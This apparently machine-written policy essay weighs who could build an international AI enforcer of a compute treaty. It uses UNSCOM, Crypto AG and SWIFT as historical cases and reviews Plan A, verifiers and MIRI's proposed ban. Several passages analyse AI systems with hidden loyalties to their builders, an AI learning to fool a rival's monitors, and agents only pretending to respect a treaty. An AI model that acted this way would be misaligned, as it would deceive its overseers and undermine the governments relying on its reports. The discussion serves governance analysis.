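The enforcer's required strength depends on how capable the agreement allows everyone else's models to be. If states may keep improving their own models, a neutral builder would have to outspend the world's richest companies every year. No public AI project so far suggests that it could.

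An agreement might instead forbid anyone outside the international laboratory to train models above a fixed limit. MAGIC's suggested limit is 10^24 FLOP, and Swiss public researchers have already used about six times that to train Apertus. The laboratory would therefore find it quite easy to stay ahead of newly trained, legal models.

The difficulty is that a government could hide a copy of an existing model like Claude Fable 5.2 before the limit took effect and run it on ordinary chips. The enforcer would have to cope with the strongest model that might survive in secret, so its builder would need to match the frontier as it stood when the limit took effect. The builder would have to catch up only once, because the frontier would no longer be advancing.

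Waiting would reduce the computing a neutral builder needs. Suppose the best model on that day had taken 10^27 FLOP, and better methods then cut the computing needed for the same ability by two-thirds each year. After two years the builder would need about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which Jupiter could supply in four and a half months. But better methods would help cheats just as much. To hold other states to the same level of ability, the treaty would have to lower its limit by two-thirds every year, and the limit would eventually catch ordinary scientific computing. Until the neutral builder finished, human inspectors would have to enforce the freeze by counting chips.

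## Would a neutral builder stay independent?

Even if a neutral agency had the chips, money and staff to build the enforcer, it would still depend on governments for engineers, equipment and somewhere to work, and every major intelligence service would want influence over it. States have turned neutral organisations to their own ends before, by placing people inside one, secretly buying one and using their laws against one.

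### Infiltration: the weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. Its first chairman was Rolf Ekeus, a diplomat from Sweden, which had not fought in the war. In an interview for Yale-UN Oral History, *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), he explained that the Council paid for the work with voluntary contributions and frozen Iraqi money so that the UN General Assembly could not use the budget to give orders. When a single Council member told Ekeus what to do, he replied that only a joint decision by the Council could bind him.

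Staffing was a weaker point, because governments lent UNSCOM most of its staff and kept paying them. Only a few countries had experts on nuclear weapons or long-range missiles, and China refused to lend any because it feared they would reveal its secrets to foreign colleagues, as Ekeus recalled in Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (1998). When he first asked governments what they knew about Iraq's weapons, only the United States answered.

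UNSCOM watched distant sites with cameras, and for three years its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. In March 1996, with Iraq's consent, it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. Gellman (1999), a Washington Post reporter who drew on unnamed US officials and documents, wrote that the American technicians who installed and maintained the system were intelligence operatives. They had hidden antennas in the relay stations to pick up microwave messages between Iraqi commanders and their troops. These messages were useful to American military planners but had little to do with banned weapons. According to his sources, the CIA told UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, but not Ekeus or his successor, Richard Butler.

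Some of UNSCOM's technical staff noticed unexplained radio bursts from the ground when American spy planes passed over, but could not trace them. An Iranian agent in Baghdad guessed in a message that the Americans were eavesdropping from the UN building. British intelligence intercepted the message and asked the US National Security Agency (NSA) about it in May 1997, but got no explanation.

UNSCOM also ran its own interception operation. In 1996 Ekeus let inspectors carry commercial radio scanners to overhear the Iraqi security units that were hiding weapons. Analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States decoded the recordings, according to a Washington Post article reproduced in Klevnas's *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying?*. In September 1996, according to Gellman, Ekeus complained to the CIA director that the commission had been "denied access to the data" from three of the missions.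 In March 1998 the United States took over the operation and installed automatic equipment that sent the signals to the NSA. It let only Butler and Duelfer see the results, and UNSCOM had no way to know whether Washington was passing on everything relevant.

### What officials admitted and what they disputed

American officials confirmed the interception that UNSCOM had approved. They also admitted that Washington had kept material that might help to destabilise Saddam Hussein, but said it had proved to be of little value. The officials argued that this intelligence was a by-product of the inspections (Lippman and Goshko, 1999, *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied*). Advisers to the UN secretary-general, Kofi Annan, said he was convinced that Washington had used the operation to penetrate the units protecting Saddam, in breach of UNSCOM's mandate. Butler said he had never approved help for any one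 state's purposes.

The hidden antennas are less certain, because no official confirmed them on the record. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?* reported that government spokesmen declined to repeat earlier denials and that a White House spokesman would not say whether UNSCOM had been kept in the dark. Ekeus doubted the story, since Iraqi technicians were constantly taking the relay stations apart and should have found anything odd. Butler reportedly told associates that if it was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". By 2002 Ekeus was accusing the United States and other powers of exploiting the inspections, for example to track Saddam's movements. Irish Times' *America 'exploited' UN Iraq arms inspectors* noted, however, that he was unclear about which incidents had happened in his time.

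Iraq had already banned the inspections in August 1998, so the reports did not end them. But the reports may have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, with China, France, Malaysia and Russia abstaining (United Nations, 1999).

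Even if the hidden antennas never existed, UNSCOM lost control of data its inspectors had collected at some risk, because it could not decode the data. A neutral agency that needed American or Chinese engineers to interpret an enforcer's logs would be in the same position.

The agency should also expect to employ spies. If each of 300 engineers had a 1 per cent chance of secretly working for a government, the chance that at least one did would be about 95 per cent. The agency could require two randomly chosen engineers to approve every change to the enforcer. If three of the 300 were agents of the same state, both approvers would be agents for about one change in 15,000. If the project made 10,000 changes a year, the chance of this happening within a year would be about even. A third approver would cut that chance to about 1 in 450 but slow the work. The rule would not have exposed the relay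 stations, however, because a colleague who approved them would have seen only working radio equipment.

### Concealed ownership: Crypto AG

Boris Hagelin, a Swede, founded Crypto AG in Switzerland in 1952 to make encryption machines. According to Swissinfo's *No official outcry in Swiss Crypto spying affair*, its first Swiss-made machine was so good that an American agency had a special manual produced so that certain customers would use codes that were easy to crack. An outside agency could compromise an AI enforcer in the same way, through its standing instructions.

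In 1970 the CIA and the West German intelligence service, the BND, secretly bought the Swiss encryption company Crypto AG and began rigging its equipment to read customers' messages. TRT World's *Parliament says Switzerland benefitted from CIA-controlled encryption firm* puts the number of customer countries at about 120, including Iran, India and Pakistan. Swiss neutrality was part of the machines' appeal, which made them more useful for spying than any American product could have been.

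Some people suspected the truth long before anyone proved it. In 1992 Iran jailed a Crypto representative for several months, and the BND allegedly paid a million dollars for his release. The intelligence expert Erich Schmidt-Eenboom said this was one reason the BND left the operation a year later, according to DW's *US, Germany spied on countries via Swiss firm*. The company was liquidated in 2018. Journalists published the full story in February 2020, fifty years after the purchase.

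The Swiss parliament's audit committee then investigated for nine months. It found that Swiss intelligence had known "since 1993" that foreign services were behind the company, according to SecurityWeek. Swiss intelligence later worked with those services to gather information abroad, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss intelligence benefited from CIA-Crypto spying affair*, and from 2002 the Swiss could read messages from the rigged machines. The Swiss officials best placed to expose the fraud were therefore benefiting from it, and the intelligence service did not tell the responsible minister.

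Experts disagree about whether Switzerland broke its neutrality. Swissinfo quotes Oliver Diggelmann, an international lawyer in Zurich, who sees a clear violation because Switzerland acted as a "sidekick" for American spying on potential enemies. The political scientist Laurent Goetschel thinks the question matters only if the authorities knew. The committee found that the intelligence service knew from 1993, but did not establish that the minister did.

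A treaty organisation would be harder to capture this way, because it has no shares to buy. A state could still secretly buy one of its contractors, such as a firm that supplied training data or maintained its cooling system. If the host's intelligence service found out, that state might offer it a share of the information in return for silence. The signatories should therefore not count on the host government to report a breach. Re-running the agency's training and comparing hashes would give them evidence that did not depend on anyone in the host country.

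### Legal and economic pressure: SWIFT

SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks, was a neutral builder in much the same sense as the agency imagined here. Banks from 15 countries founded it in 1973, partly because they did not want to depend on a system that a single American bank was promoting. The United States did not need to own or infiltrate SWIFT to influence it.

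SWIFT kept a full copy of its traffic at a data centre in Virginia. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed records held there, and SWIFT complied. It obtained some safeguards, including observers who could stop improper searches. The arrangement did not become public until 2006, when The New York Times reported it. SWIFT then opened a centre in Switzerland so that messages within Europe would no longer pass through the United States. Washington regained access in 2010 through an agreement with the European Union, after the European Parliament had rejected an earlier version.

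In 2012, as members of Congress pressed for sanctions on SWIFT itself, the EU ordered SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks, and SWIFT cut off about 30. It reconnected most of them after the 2015 nuclear deal. When the United States left the deal and restored its sanctions in 2018, SWIFT suspended Iranian banks again, although the EU had not ordered it to and had told European companies not to obey the American sanctions.

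The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman made SWIFT one of their main examples in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks tend to concentrate on a few hubs, because each new member gains most by joining the network that others already use. A state with power over a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). To do either, it needs legal authority over the hub and agencies capable of using that authority. The United States had both, even though SWIFT was a Belgian company.

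An enforcer would be such a hub by design. It would collect evidence from every signatory and could shut down any site, so a state with legal power over its operator could spy on other countries and disable their data centres. The agency would have to consider every way it was exposed to another country's law, including through its banks, software suppliers and employees' citizenship. A supplier state could also threaten to withhold the next generation of chips. Putting SWIFT's data centres in a neutral country would have kept its records from an American subpoena, but would not have protected it from American sanctions.

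### Oaths, immunities and officials who held out

International organisations have legal protections that SWIFT lacked. Article 100 of the UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or accept instructions from any government, and obliges member states not to try to influence them. When they join, staff promise in writing to follow this rule. Treaties also protect staff from prosecution for their official acts and bar national authorities from searching UN premises.

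UNMOVIC, UNSCOM's successor, relied more heavily on these protections. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the panels*, reported a panel's recommendations for resuming inspections. The panel wanted governments to give the inspectors intelligence and get none back. It also wanted the inspectors to buy their own monitoring technology and make less use of staff paid by their governments. The plan for UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000) made most of its staff UN employees under Article 100. Iraqi oil exports funded UNMOVIC, according to its *Basic facts*.

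Such rules work poorly against people who mean to break them in secret. Åke Sellström, a Swedish inspector, told Swedish television that one UNSCOM colleague made too many copies of documents and that others visited their embassies at night, although they were not supposed to (NZ Herald). Immunity does not stop eavesdropping either. Chesterman (2006) describes a leaked NSA plan from early 2003 to intercept the calls and emails of Security Council delegations before a vote on Iraq. Most diplomats in New York already assumed that American and other services were listening.

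Officials have done better at resisting open pressure. In 1991 Ekeus stopped American team leaders from reporting their findings directly to Washington. He also refused the US Congress's demand to publish the names of Iraq's foreign suppliers, because governments would have stopped giving UNSCOM information. In early 2003, while Washington was pressing for war, Hans Blix of UNMOVIC and Mohamed ElBaradei of the IAEA told the Council they had found no proof of revived weapons programmes. ElBaradei added that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, and American investigators later found no stockpiles of banned weapons.

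Officials who act independently can lose their jobs. In April 2002, after an American campaign, the member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons voted 48 to 7, with 43 abstentions, to remove its head, José Bustani. An international tribunal ruled in 2003 that his dismissal was unlawful and awarded him damages, but he already had a successor. The International Criminal Court has come under similar pressure. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor because of arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. He lost access to his Microsoft email account, though the company denied cutting off the court. In July the judges refused to withdraw the warrants.

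Blix and ElBaradei could tell the truth partly because governments remained free to ignore them. A state could not ignore the operator of an enforcer, so it would have much more reason to remove or threaten the people in charge. Several other governments might support that state, since each could be the next to face a shutdown.

### If the builder did stay independent

If the agency succeeded, it would have the whole builder's advantage, and the enforcer's hidden loyalty might be to the agency's own survival. A neutral body can gain an information advantage quickly. According to Ekeus, UNSCOM knew more about Iraq within several years than any government or intelligence service, because it could combine their reports with what its inspectors saw.

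UNSCOM could do little with that knowledge by itself. Duelfer recalled in a United Nations interview that the commission's only authority in Iraq was the Security Council's support, so it had influence only while the Council was united. An enforcer able to act without its sponsors would not have this limit. Its staff might sincerely believe that whatever protected the agency's budget and powers also protected peace.

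Great powers would also be tempted to seize an independent agency. A small host country could not defend it against them, just as the American consultants of 1946 accepted that UN guards could not defend an atomic plant against the surrounding nation. A great power might attack just to keep its rival from getting the enforcer. If Washington and Beijing each saw a 30 per cent chance that the other had secretly captured the agency, both would prefer war to waiting, even if the agency was honest, because a state attacks above about 26 per cent in the worked example of Fearon's model. Estimates of 30 per cent would not be absurd after UNSCOM and Crypto AG.

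The agency could reduce the danger by spreading its sites across several neutral countries, so that no single raid could capture the whole system. It could also use the enforcer to defend itself, but it would then have power over every state, and the governments that created it could not control it.

### Custodian, assembler or tester

A neutral party would be a less valuable target if it had a smaller job. For example, the United States and China could design the enforcer together and ask a neutral party only to keep, assemble or test it.

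Enemies have used neutral custodians successfully for simpler things. In January 1981 the United States and Iran, which would not deal with each other directly, settled the hostage crisis through Algeria. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. When Algeria certified that the 52 American hostages had left Iran, the bank released the money under the agreed terms. The job lasted a few hours, anyone could see whether the hostages had left, and Algeria could not keep a copy of the money. The custodian of an enforcer would have to spend decades holding something far easier to copy.

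The agency should therefore hold only a share of the key. The United States, China and the agency could each hold one share. If any two shares are enough to run or change the enforcer, the agency has the deciding vote, and a great power that secretly controlled the agency would control the enforcer too. If all three are necessary, infiltrating the agency gains a great power only a veto, which it already has. The agency's veto would still be useful, because it could stop the two great powers from using the enforcer against everyone else. The drawback is that a third party could then paralyse the system.

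An assembler would take code and data that both sides had approved, train the model in its own data centre and encrypt the weights as soon as training ended, so neither rival would have a finished system before the other. Assembly takes much less skill than designing a frontier model. But the assembler would need its own technicians to install and maintain the machines, or it would repeat UNSCOM's mistake with the relay stations. It would also need enough chips for a frontier training run, or the loan of an existing site.

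A tester would need the least equipment. Rivals could give it test cases they would never show each other, such as records of how their own secret sites had escaped detection. The tester would report how often the enforcer caught these cases and how often the enforcer raised false alarms in each country.

| Role | Parts of the advantage it reduces | What it leaves with the designers |
|---|---|---|
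| Custodian | Custody, and information if it also controls the logs | Copies made before handover, and any hidden loyalty |
| Assembler | Head start, custody during training, and some chances to plant a loyalty | Know-how, and any bias in the approved data |
| Tester | Biased rules, and some hidden loyalties | Know-how, and loyalties that no test triggers |

Whichever of these roles the neutral party takes, the signatories would still have the power to write the rules, and the designers would keep their know-how.

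If bodies in different countries did the three jobs, an infiltrator would have to succeed more than once. A spy in the testing body could learn which kinds of cheating the enforcer missed but could not change the weights. Someone who infiltrated the custodian could block an update but not write one. The tester would still be a valuable target because it would hold both sides' secrets. Ekeus found that governments gave UNSCOM more information once they believed it could keep their secrets safe, and he thought a single leak would have stopped the sharing. Washington and Beijing might therefore start by giving a tester only old or invented cases, so its first verdicts would reveal little about the methods of cheating that worried them most.

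## Building several enforcers, or a weaker one

Even with custodians, assemblers and testers, the world would still have one very strong machine. Governments could instead build several machines that watch one another, one too weak to rule anybody, or none at all. An enforcer's strength and its builder's advantage both come from its ability to overrule a state. A weaker system would give its builder less advantage, but a determined cheat would be more likely to succeed.

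### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for parallel systems is Plan A, the scenario whose growth figures showed how a lead can compound. *AI 2040*, by the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that wrote *AI 2027*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down. In the scenario, a deal between the United States and China delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

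According to 80,000 Hours' *#253*, an interview with the project's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, the deal would have each country regulate its own companies and let every country check what the others were doing, without creating a global regulator.

The checking starts with chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, describes the steps on Astral Codex Ten. The two governments would tell the few companies that design and make AI chips to supply only licensed customers, and would send inspectors to the factories. They would then trace the chips already sold through customer records and the heavy power use of large data centres. The project estimates that they could find 98.5 per cent of these chips. The chips they found would go into licensed data centres open to the other side's auditors.

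The missing chips could still matter. A reader commenting on *additional research for plan a* quotes the project's estimate that a skilled Chinese operation, begun a year before the deal, could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving Washington clear evidence. The middle estimate is 1.5 million H100 equivalents, about as much as the largest single site had in late 2026. Alexander reports that the project expects a hidden programme to need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, but the team's intuitions differed and it remains very uncertain.

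Inside the research data centres, companies would have to publish their model designs, training methods and safety techniques. Data centres that only serve customers would stay private. A consortium of governments would decide which published methods were too dangerous to use. The consortium would also set a ceiling on how capable any model could be, and both countries would raise it at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at the level of the best human experts and put very large numbers of models at that level to work on the control problem.

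Around 2040, once governments were confident that AI systems reliably pursued the goals people gave them, they would give those systems the final say on the most dangerous decisions. The American president and the Chinese leader would still make policy, but an AI would control the nuclear missiles and could refuse to launch them if there was no good reason to.

Until then, each side would enforce the deal by holding the other's computers hostage. The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would build its own in Canada. The chips would also need regular "continue" messages from the rival to keep running. A country that broke the deal would lose its machines and presumably destroy the other's in return. The project calls this mutually assured compute destruction.

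### What happens to the six parts

No party would own a global enforcer before 2040, so most parts of the builder's advantage would be small, though the handover would restore some of it.

| Part | Before the handover | After the handover |
|---|---|---|
| Head start | Small, because everyone has the same methods and the same ceiling | Small, unless someone trained a stronger system in secret |
| Hidden loyalty | Easier to find, because outsiders can study the training and rival companies' AIs watch one another | Most dangerous, because a disloyal system could control a nuclear arsenal |
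| Custody | Each country runs its own models within reach of its rival | Held by whoever can retrain or replace the AI in charge of the weapons |
| Rule-writing | Governments bargain over each case | Held by whoever decided which orders the AI should refuse |
| Information | Research is public, but governments may see much private use of AI | The AI systems also see military orders |
| Know-how | Nearly gone, because the methods are public | Nearly gone |

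The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* focuses on the information row. Under Plan A, auditors would tap the traffic into and out of data centres. Companies could discard customers' queries unread, but with full privacy on at most 100,000 H100 equivalents worldwide, while the plan envisages up to 100 billion without that privacy. Governments could therefore read almost everything people and businesses asked an AI to do. The plan would keep a single builder from holding the information advantage, but would give every government much of that advantage over its own citizens. One of the plan's authors replied that it would still work if a much larger share of the computing were private.

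Before 2040 the deal would also have only one punishment stronger than a protest, which would be to destroy the offending government's data centres. Nobody would believe a threat to do that over a minor violation.

### The tools nobody has finished

Alexander expects the monitoring equipment to be ready within one or two years. Kokotajlo puts its initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars, or perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the price of each new data centre. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, even under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that governments could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort.

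They have not made that effort yet. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* reports progress grades from Amodo, a hardware engineering firm. The basic algorithms have advanced a good deal, but Amodo rated four other tasks as not on track: securing the computers that repeat a data centre's work, reporting the results, ensuring nobody has tampered with the network taps, and physical security and audits. Nobody had begun attacking the repeat-the-work method to find its weaknesses. Both firms work on this technology and would gain from more funding, but they know better than most what is missing.

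Amodo is building a pilot on a single rack of Nvidia chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. It has also tested a way to wipe a machine's memory and prove that nothing undeclared remains. Wiping one current Nvidia system takes about 24 hours, mostly because its disks are slow, according to Amodo's *Memory Wipes*. Amodo estimates 43 minutes without the disks.

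In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the scenario goes from immature prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. He also disputes the project's claim that the system would need no trust, because each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. He thinks monitoring could show that a state had broken a rule, but could not give it a reason to stay in the agreement after its leaders or its relative power changed.

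### Would the threat work?

Tom Davidson accepts the basic logic of Plan A, but in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* he worries that the deal holds back software while the number of chips keeps growing. He calculates that the world's compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, about five times as fast. An explosion that would have lasted a year in 2030 would last about two weeks in 2033 (365 days ÷ 25) and about 14 hours in 2040 (365 days ÷ 625).

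The watchers would have to notice a breach, decide what to do and destroy the machines within that time. In 2033, an inspection team might manage it. By 2040, a single memory wipe at Amodo's present speed would take longer than the explosion. The cheating state could also copy its new weights elsewhere while its rival hesitated.

Acting quickly conflicts with avoiding mistakes. If the world had 1,000 monitored sites, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of setting off a false alarm, there would be about 37 false alarms a year. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* warns that an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every technical fault as cheating, and recommends agreed steps of disclosure and investigation to establish whether the cause was error or bad faith. Governments could hardly complete those steps in 14 hours.

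*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* points out that nuclear deterrence has an advantage here because radar can detect a missile launch. The sign of an AI breakout, by contrast, might be the divided opinion of an expert panel. A government might also carry out the threat for reasons unrelated to a breakout. For example, if China's economy depended less on AI chips than America's, Beijing might gain by provoking the destruction of both countries' machines.

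Davidson worries most that the injured party would choose not to punish a cheat. Suppose China caught the United States cheating in 2040. By the plan's figures, the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute and China 20 per cent. Each country would also keep some chips in storage, out of the other's reach, and the United States would own 80 per cent of the world's stored chips to China's 8. If each side destroyed the other's working machines, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much. It would do better to race, unless it thought racing would probably end in losing control of the AI. Punishing the United States would also mean destroying chip factories and robots, because it could otherwise rebuild quickly. Davidson estimates that this would destroy most of the physical economy.

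He suggests programming highly reliable AI systems to bomb the data centres whenever they detect a violation, without human approval. Such a system would be a global AI enforcer, because it would detect breaches of a worldwide agreement and act against them. If each side built its own, neither would have to trust the other's, but a hidden fault in either could destroy most of both economies.

Davidson would rather start by limiting chips and factories while software improved slowly. A cheat would then have less compute to exploit, and governments could permit more chips later, which is far easier than removing them. But software is harder to contain, because a hidden programme can learn the methods from others. The AI Futures Project would therefore grow compute and restrict algorithms, though *additional research for plan a* treats Davidson's alternative as worth its own scenario.

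### When one side improves faster

Supporters of parallel systems can argue that two rival enforcers are safer than one, because each keeps the other honest. Let *d* be the chance that a state detects its rival's cheating in time, and *e* the chance that it then carries out its threat. A cheat gains *G* if it escapes punishment and loses *L* if it doesn't, so cheating pays when

*de* < *G*/(*G* + *L*).

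If the gain is 10 and the loss 30, cheating is worthwhile when the chance of being both detected and punished is below 25 per cent. Suppose the United States and China each detect 90 per cent of the other's cheating and would punish what they detect half the time. The chance is then 45 per cent, so neither cheats.

Now suppose the American system improves faster and learns to fool Chinese monitors, cutting China's detection rate to 40 per cent. The chance that China would both catch and punish the United States falls to 20 per cent. The United States can now gain by cheating, while China still can't. The figures are invented, but the agreement always depends on whichever country is worse at monitoring the other.

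If China's leaders saw the American system pulling ahead, they would have reason to cheat first or to attack while their monitors still worked. This is the same problem as in Fearon's model, and here the shift in power comes from the gap between the two enforcers.

A side whose AI improves faster might gain less if the monitoring relied on physical measurements. A power meter or a chip count does not become less accurate just because the other side's AI improves, though a more capable AI might find better ways to tamper with the meter. Davidson expects a defector to use millions of expert-level AI systems to look for weaknesses in the monitoring. He would train every AI in the world to refuse that work, but he admits that strengthening the monitors also requires studying their weaknesses.

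Plan A relies mainly on a shared ceiling to stop any country from pulling ahead. The ceiling would fail if someone discovered a way to build superintelligence with few chips. In an online discussion started by the AI Futures Project, a critic of the plan wanted countries to place inspectors in one another's laboratories and keep such a method secret from everyone else. Another participant pointed out that Washington and Beijing would then both know the method, and either could use it in secret. Publishing the method would be worse, because everyone would have it and counting chips would no longer protect anybody.

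A third strong power would complicate mutual watching too. If Europe caught up, it would presumably put some data centres within America's reach and others within China's. America would then depend on China to punish part of a European breach, and China and Europe could cheat together.

### Odds of adoption and survival

Friedman reports that the AI Futures Project's own analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at 48 per cent, or about 6 per cent a year. He also quotes individual authors who give Plan A a 3 to 15 per cent chance of happening, while 80,000 Hours puts the chance of something like it at 5 to 20 per cent. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if governments adopt the plan, but thinks every alternative is worse.

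Friedman's main objection is about bargaining. Beijing would like the plan because China would get American algorithms and time to catch up, and Washington would probably refuse it for the same reason. If the deal preserved the American lead, China would regard it as containment. Davidson similarly worries that after a collapse, China would be in a much stronger position to win a race than it is today and could end up dominating the world.

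The plan also lacks a way to settle disputes. In its account of 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on models that learn while they work. American regulators want a ban, and Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents "bargain and threaten" until Xi agrees. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that governments sign agreements to replace such contests with procedures, and that they would hesitate to make their economies vulnerable without those procedures. The plan's author replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. By August 2026 Kokotajlo had changed his mind, telling Lawfare that the United States should probably regulate its own companies seriously before seeking a deal with China.

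### Treaty-following AI

States could also rely on treaty-following AI. If an officer told such an agent to design a banned weapon or falsify a declaration, the agent would refuse. Unlike an enforcer, it would never enter another country's data centres.

Such refusals could matter a lot once AI systems had replaced the scientists, soldiers and clerks who might now object to cheating or talk about it. The refusals would also partly solve Fearon's commitment problem, because a government's promise is more believable when its own AI systems will not help break it.

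Inspectors from outside the government would have to check that the agent really refuses forbidden orders and that the government keeps no other system that obeys them. They could test the first by giving the agent forbidden orders, comparing its hash with that of the approved version, and re-running parts of its training. The second is harder to check, since the government could give the forbidden work to an older model or to people. The guarantee would therefore cover only as much of the government's computing as inspectors could monitor.

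Identical agents also tend to fail together. If a carefully worded order deceives one copy, it will probably deceive every copy, whereas a thousand clerks would not all fall for the same trick. A state that wanted to reassure its rivals could use agents from several developers.

Each country would build its own system, so no builder would gain custody of another country's machines or see into its laboratories. Of the six parts of the builder's advantage, these two would shrink the most. The leading country would keep its head start and its know-how. Everyone would expect each agent to serve its own government, so the worry about hidden loyalty would become a worry that the agent only pretended to respect the treaty. The signatories would write the treaty together, but each country's engineers would teach its agents how to read an unclear clause. The signatories could reduce the engineers'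 influence over interpretation by agreeing on a large set of worked cases before signing.

This arrangement cannot stop a state that openly leaves the treaty, or one that never signed. It also works only if retraining an agent is slow or visible, because otherwise a government could quickly and secretly remove the restraint.

### A leading state that restrains itself

Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026) deals with a leading country that has no agreement to enforce. It would bind its own AI systems to respect other states' sovereignty, to convince its rivals that they need not attack before it pulls ahead.

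The worked example of Fearon's model suggests roughly how convincing the restraint would have to be. In it, the rival attacked when it saw more than about a 26 per cent chance that the builder would become overwhelmingly strong and use that strength. Suppose China sees a 60 per cent chance that the United States will become that strong. If the measures persuade China that the United States would then have only a one in three chance of abandoning its restraint, the combined chance falls to 20 per cent and China waits. If China thinks the chance of abandonment is one in two, the combined chance is 30 per cent and China attacks.

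American engineers would keep the head start, the weights, the know-how and the power to write the rules. Outsiders could study a public specification and perhaps test the system, which would help against biased rules and some hidden loyalties. The leading country would not inspect its rivals, so it would collect no information from them. Everything else would depend on whether a later government could undo the restraint. Patell and Guest's distinction between costly signals and foreclosure guarantees matters here, because it is much easier to rewrite a set of instructions than to redesign millions of chips.

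Restraint conflicts with enforcement, because an AI that must respect every country's sovereignty cannot shut down a secret laboratory abroad, however dangerous the laboratory is. The leading country could make an exception for states that had consented by treaty, but then it would be running an enforcer.

### Verifiers without the power to compel

The builder of an AI verifier would not gain the most valuable advantage, because whoever has custody of a verifier can delay or falsify a report but cannot disable a country's data centres. The builder's head start and know-how would also matter much less if the verifier's task were narrow enough for a neutral builder to manage. The information advantage would hardly shrink, because a verifier needs the same access to laboratories and data centres as an enforcer.

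Governments can safely build more than one verifier. Suppose the United States and China each build one, and each catches 80 per cent of breaches and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of innocent cases, independently of the other. If an alarm from either one sends in human inspectors, together they catch 96 per cent of breaches and send inspectors needlessly in nearly 10 per cent of innocent cases. If the American verifier had a hidden loyalty and ignored every American breach, the Chinese one would still catch 80 per cent of them.

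Two verifiers can use a rule that lets either one act alone more safely than two enforcers can, because a needless inspection does little harm. With enforcers, the same rule would expose nearly 10 per cent of innocent sites to a shutdown. Requiring both enforcers to agree would cut that to 0.25 per cent, but a state whose own enforcer was secretly loyal to it could never be punished.

How much weaker a verifier is than an enforcer depends on the governments that receive its reports, and they may find it inconvenient to act against an ally. If a cheater could win within two weeks, a month of diplomacy after the report would be too slow.

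### A ban that people enforce

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would forbid superintelligence and build no enforcer. Its draft agreement, published in November 2025, relies on states and human inspectors. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes fifteen articles, the first modelled on the opening of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Signatories may not develop or deploy superintelligence or let anyone under their jurisdiction work towards it. They need not enforce the ban on countries outside the agreement, but they must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures to do so.

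The draft would require monitoring of training runs above 10^22 FLOP and ban any above 10^24. It would also ban further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. At 40 per cent efficiency, one server with eight H100 chips would pass the 10^22 monitoring threshold in about 36 days, so inspectors would have to watch many universities and ordinary businesses as well as the large AI companies.

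If no enforcer were built, nobody could give it a hidden loyalty or control its off-switch. Countries that are ahead when the ban begins would still keep some advantages, including their trained engineers and possibly copies of their strongest models. The United States and China would have the most influence over the rules because they would lead the coalition. Inspectors would still see secrets, and MIRI's researchers accept that their agreement risks leaking sensitive information. They also accept that it gives up the American lead and opens some paths to authoritarian rule, though they think it opens fewer than the present course does.

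The ban would depend on finding hidden chips. A secret project with 100,000 H100-class chips could finish a 10^24 FLOP run in about seven hours and a 10^27 FLOP run in about nine and a half months. Under Plan A, the legal models would be far ahead of anything the project could produce, but after years of a ban, the project might have the best AI in the world, and nobody would have a comparable system to use against it. Governments enforcing the ban would have to detect the project early and be willing to bomb it if sanctions failed.

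MIRI intends the ban to last until people know how to build superintelligence safely. The signatories would then have to decide who should build it, and that builder would have the same opportunities as the builder of an enforcer. By then, though, the rivals would have had years of practice inspecting one another.
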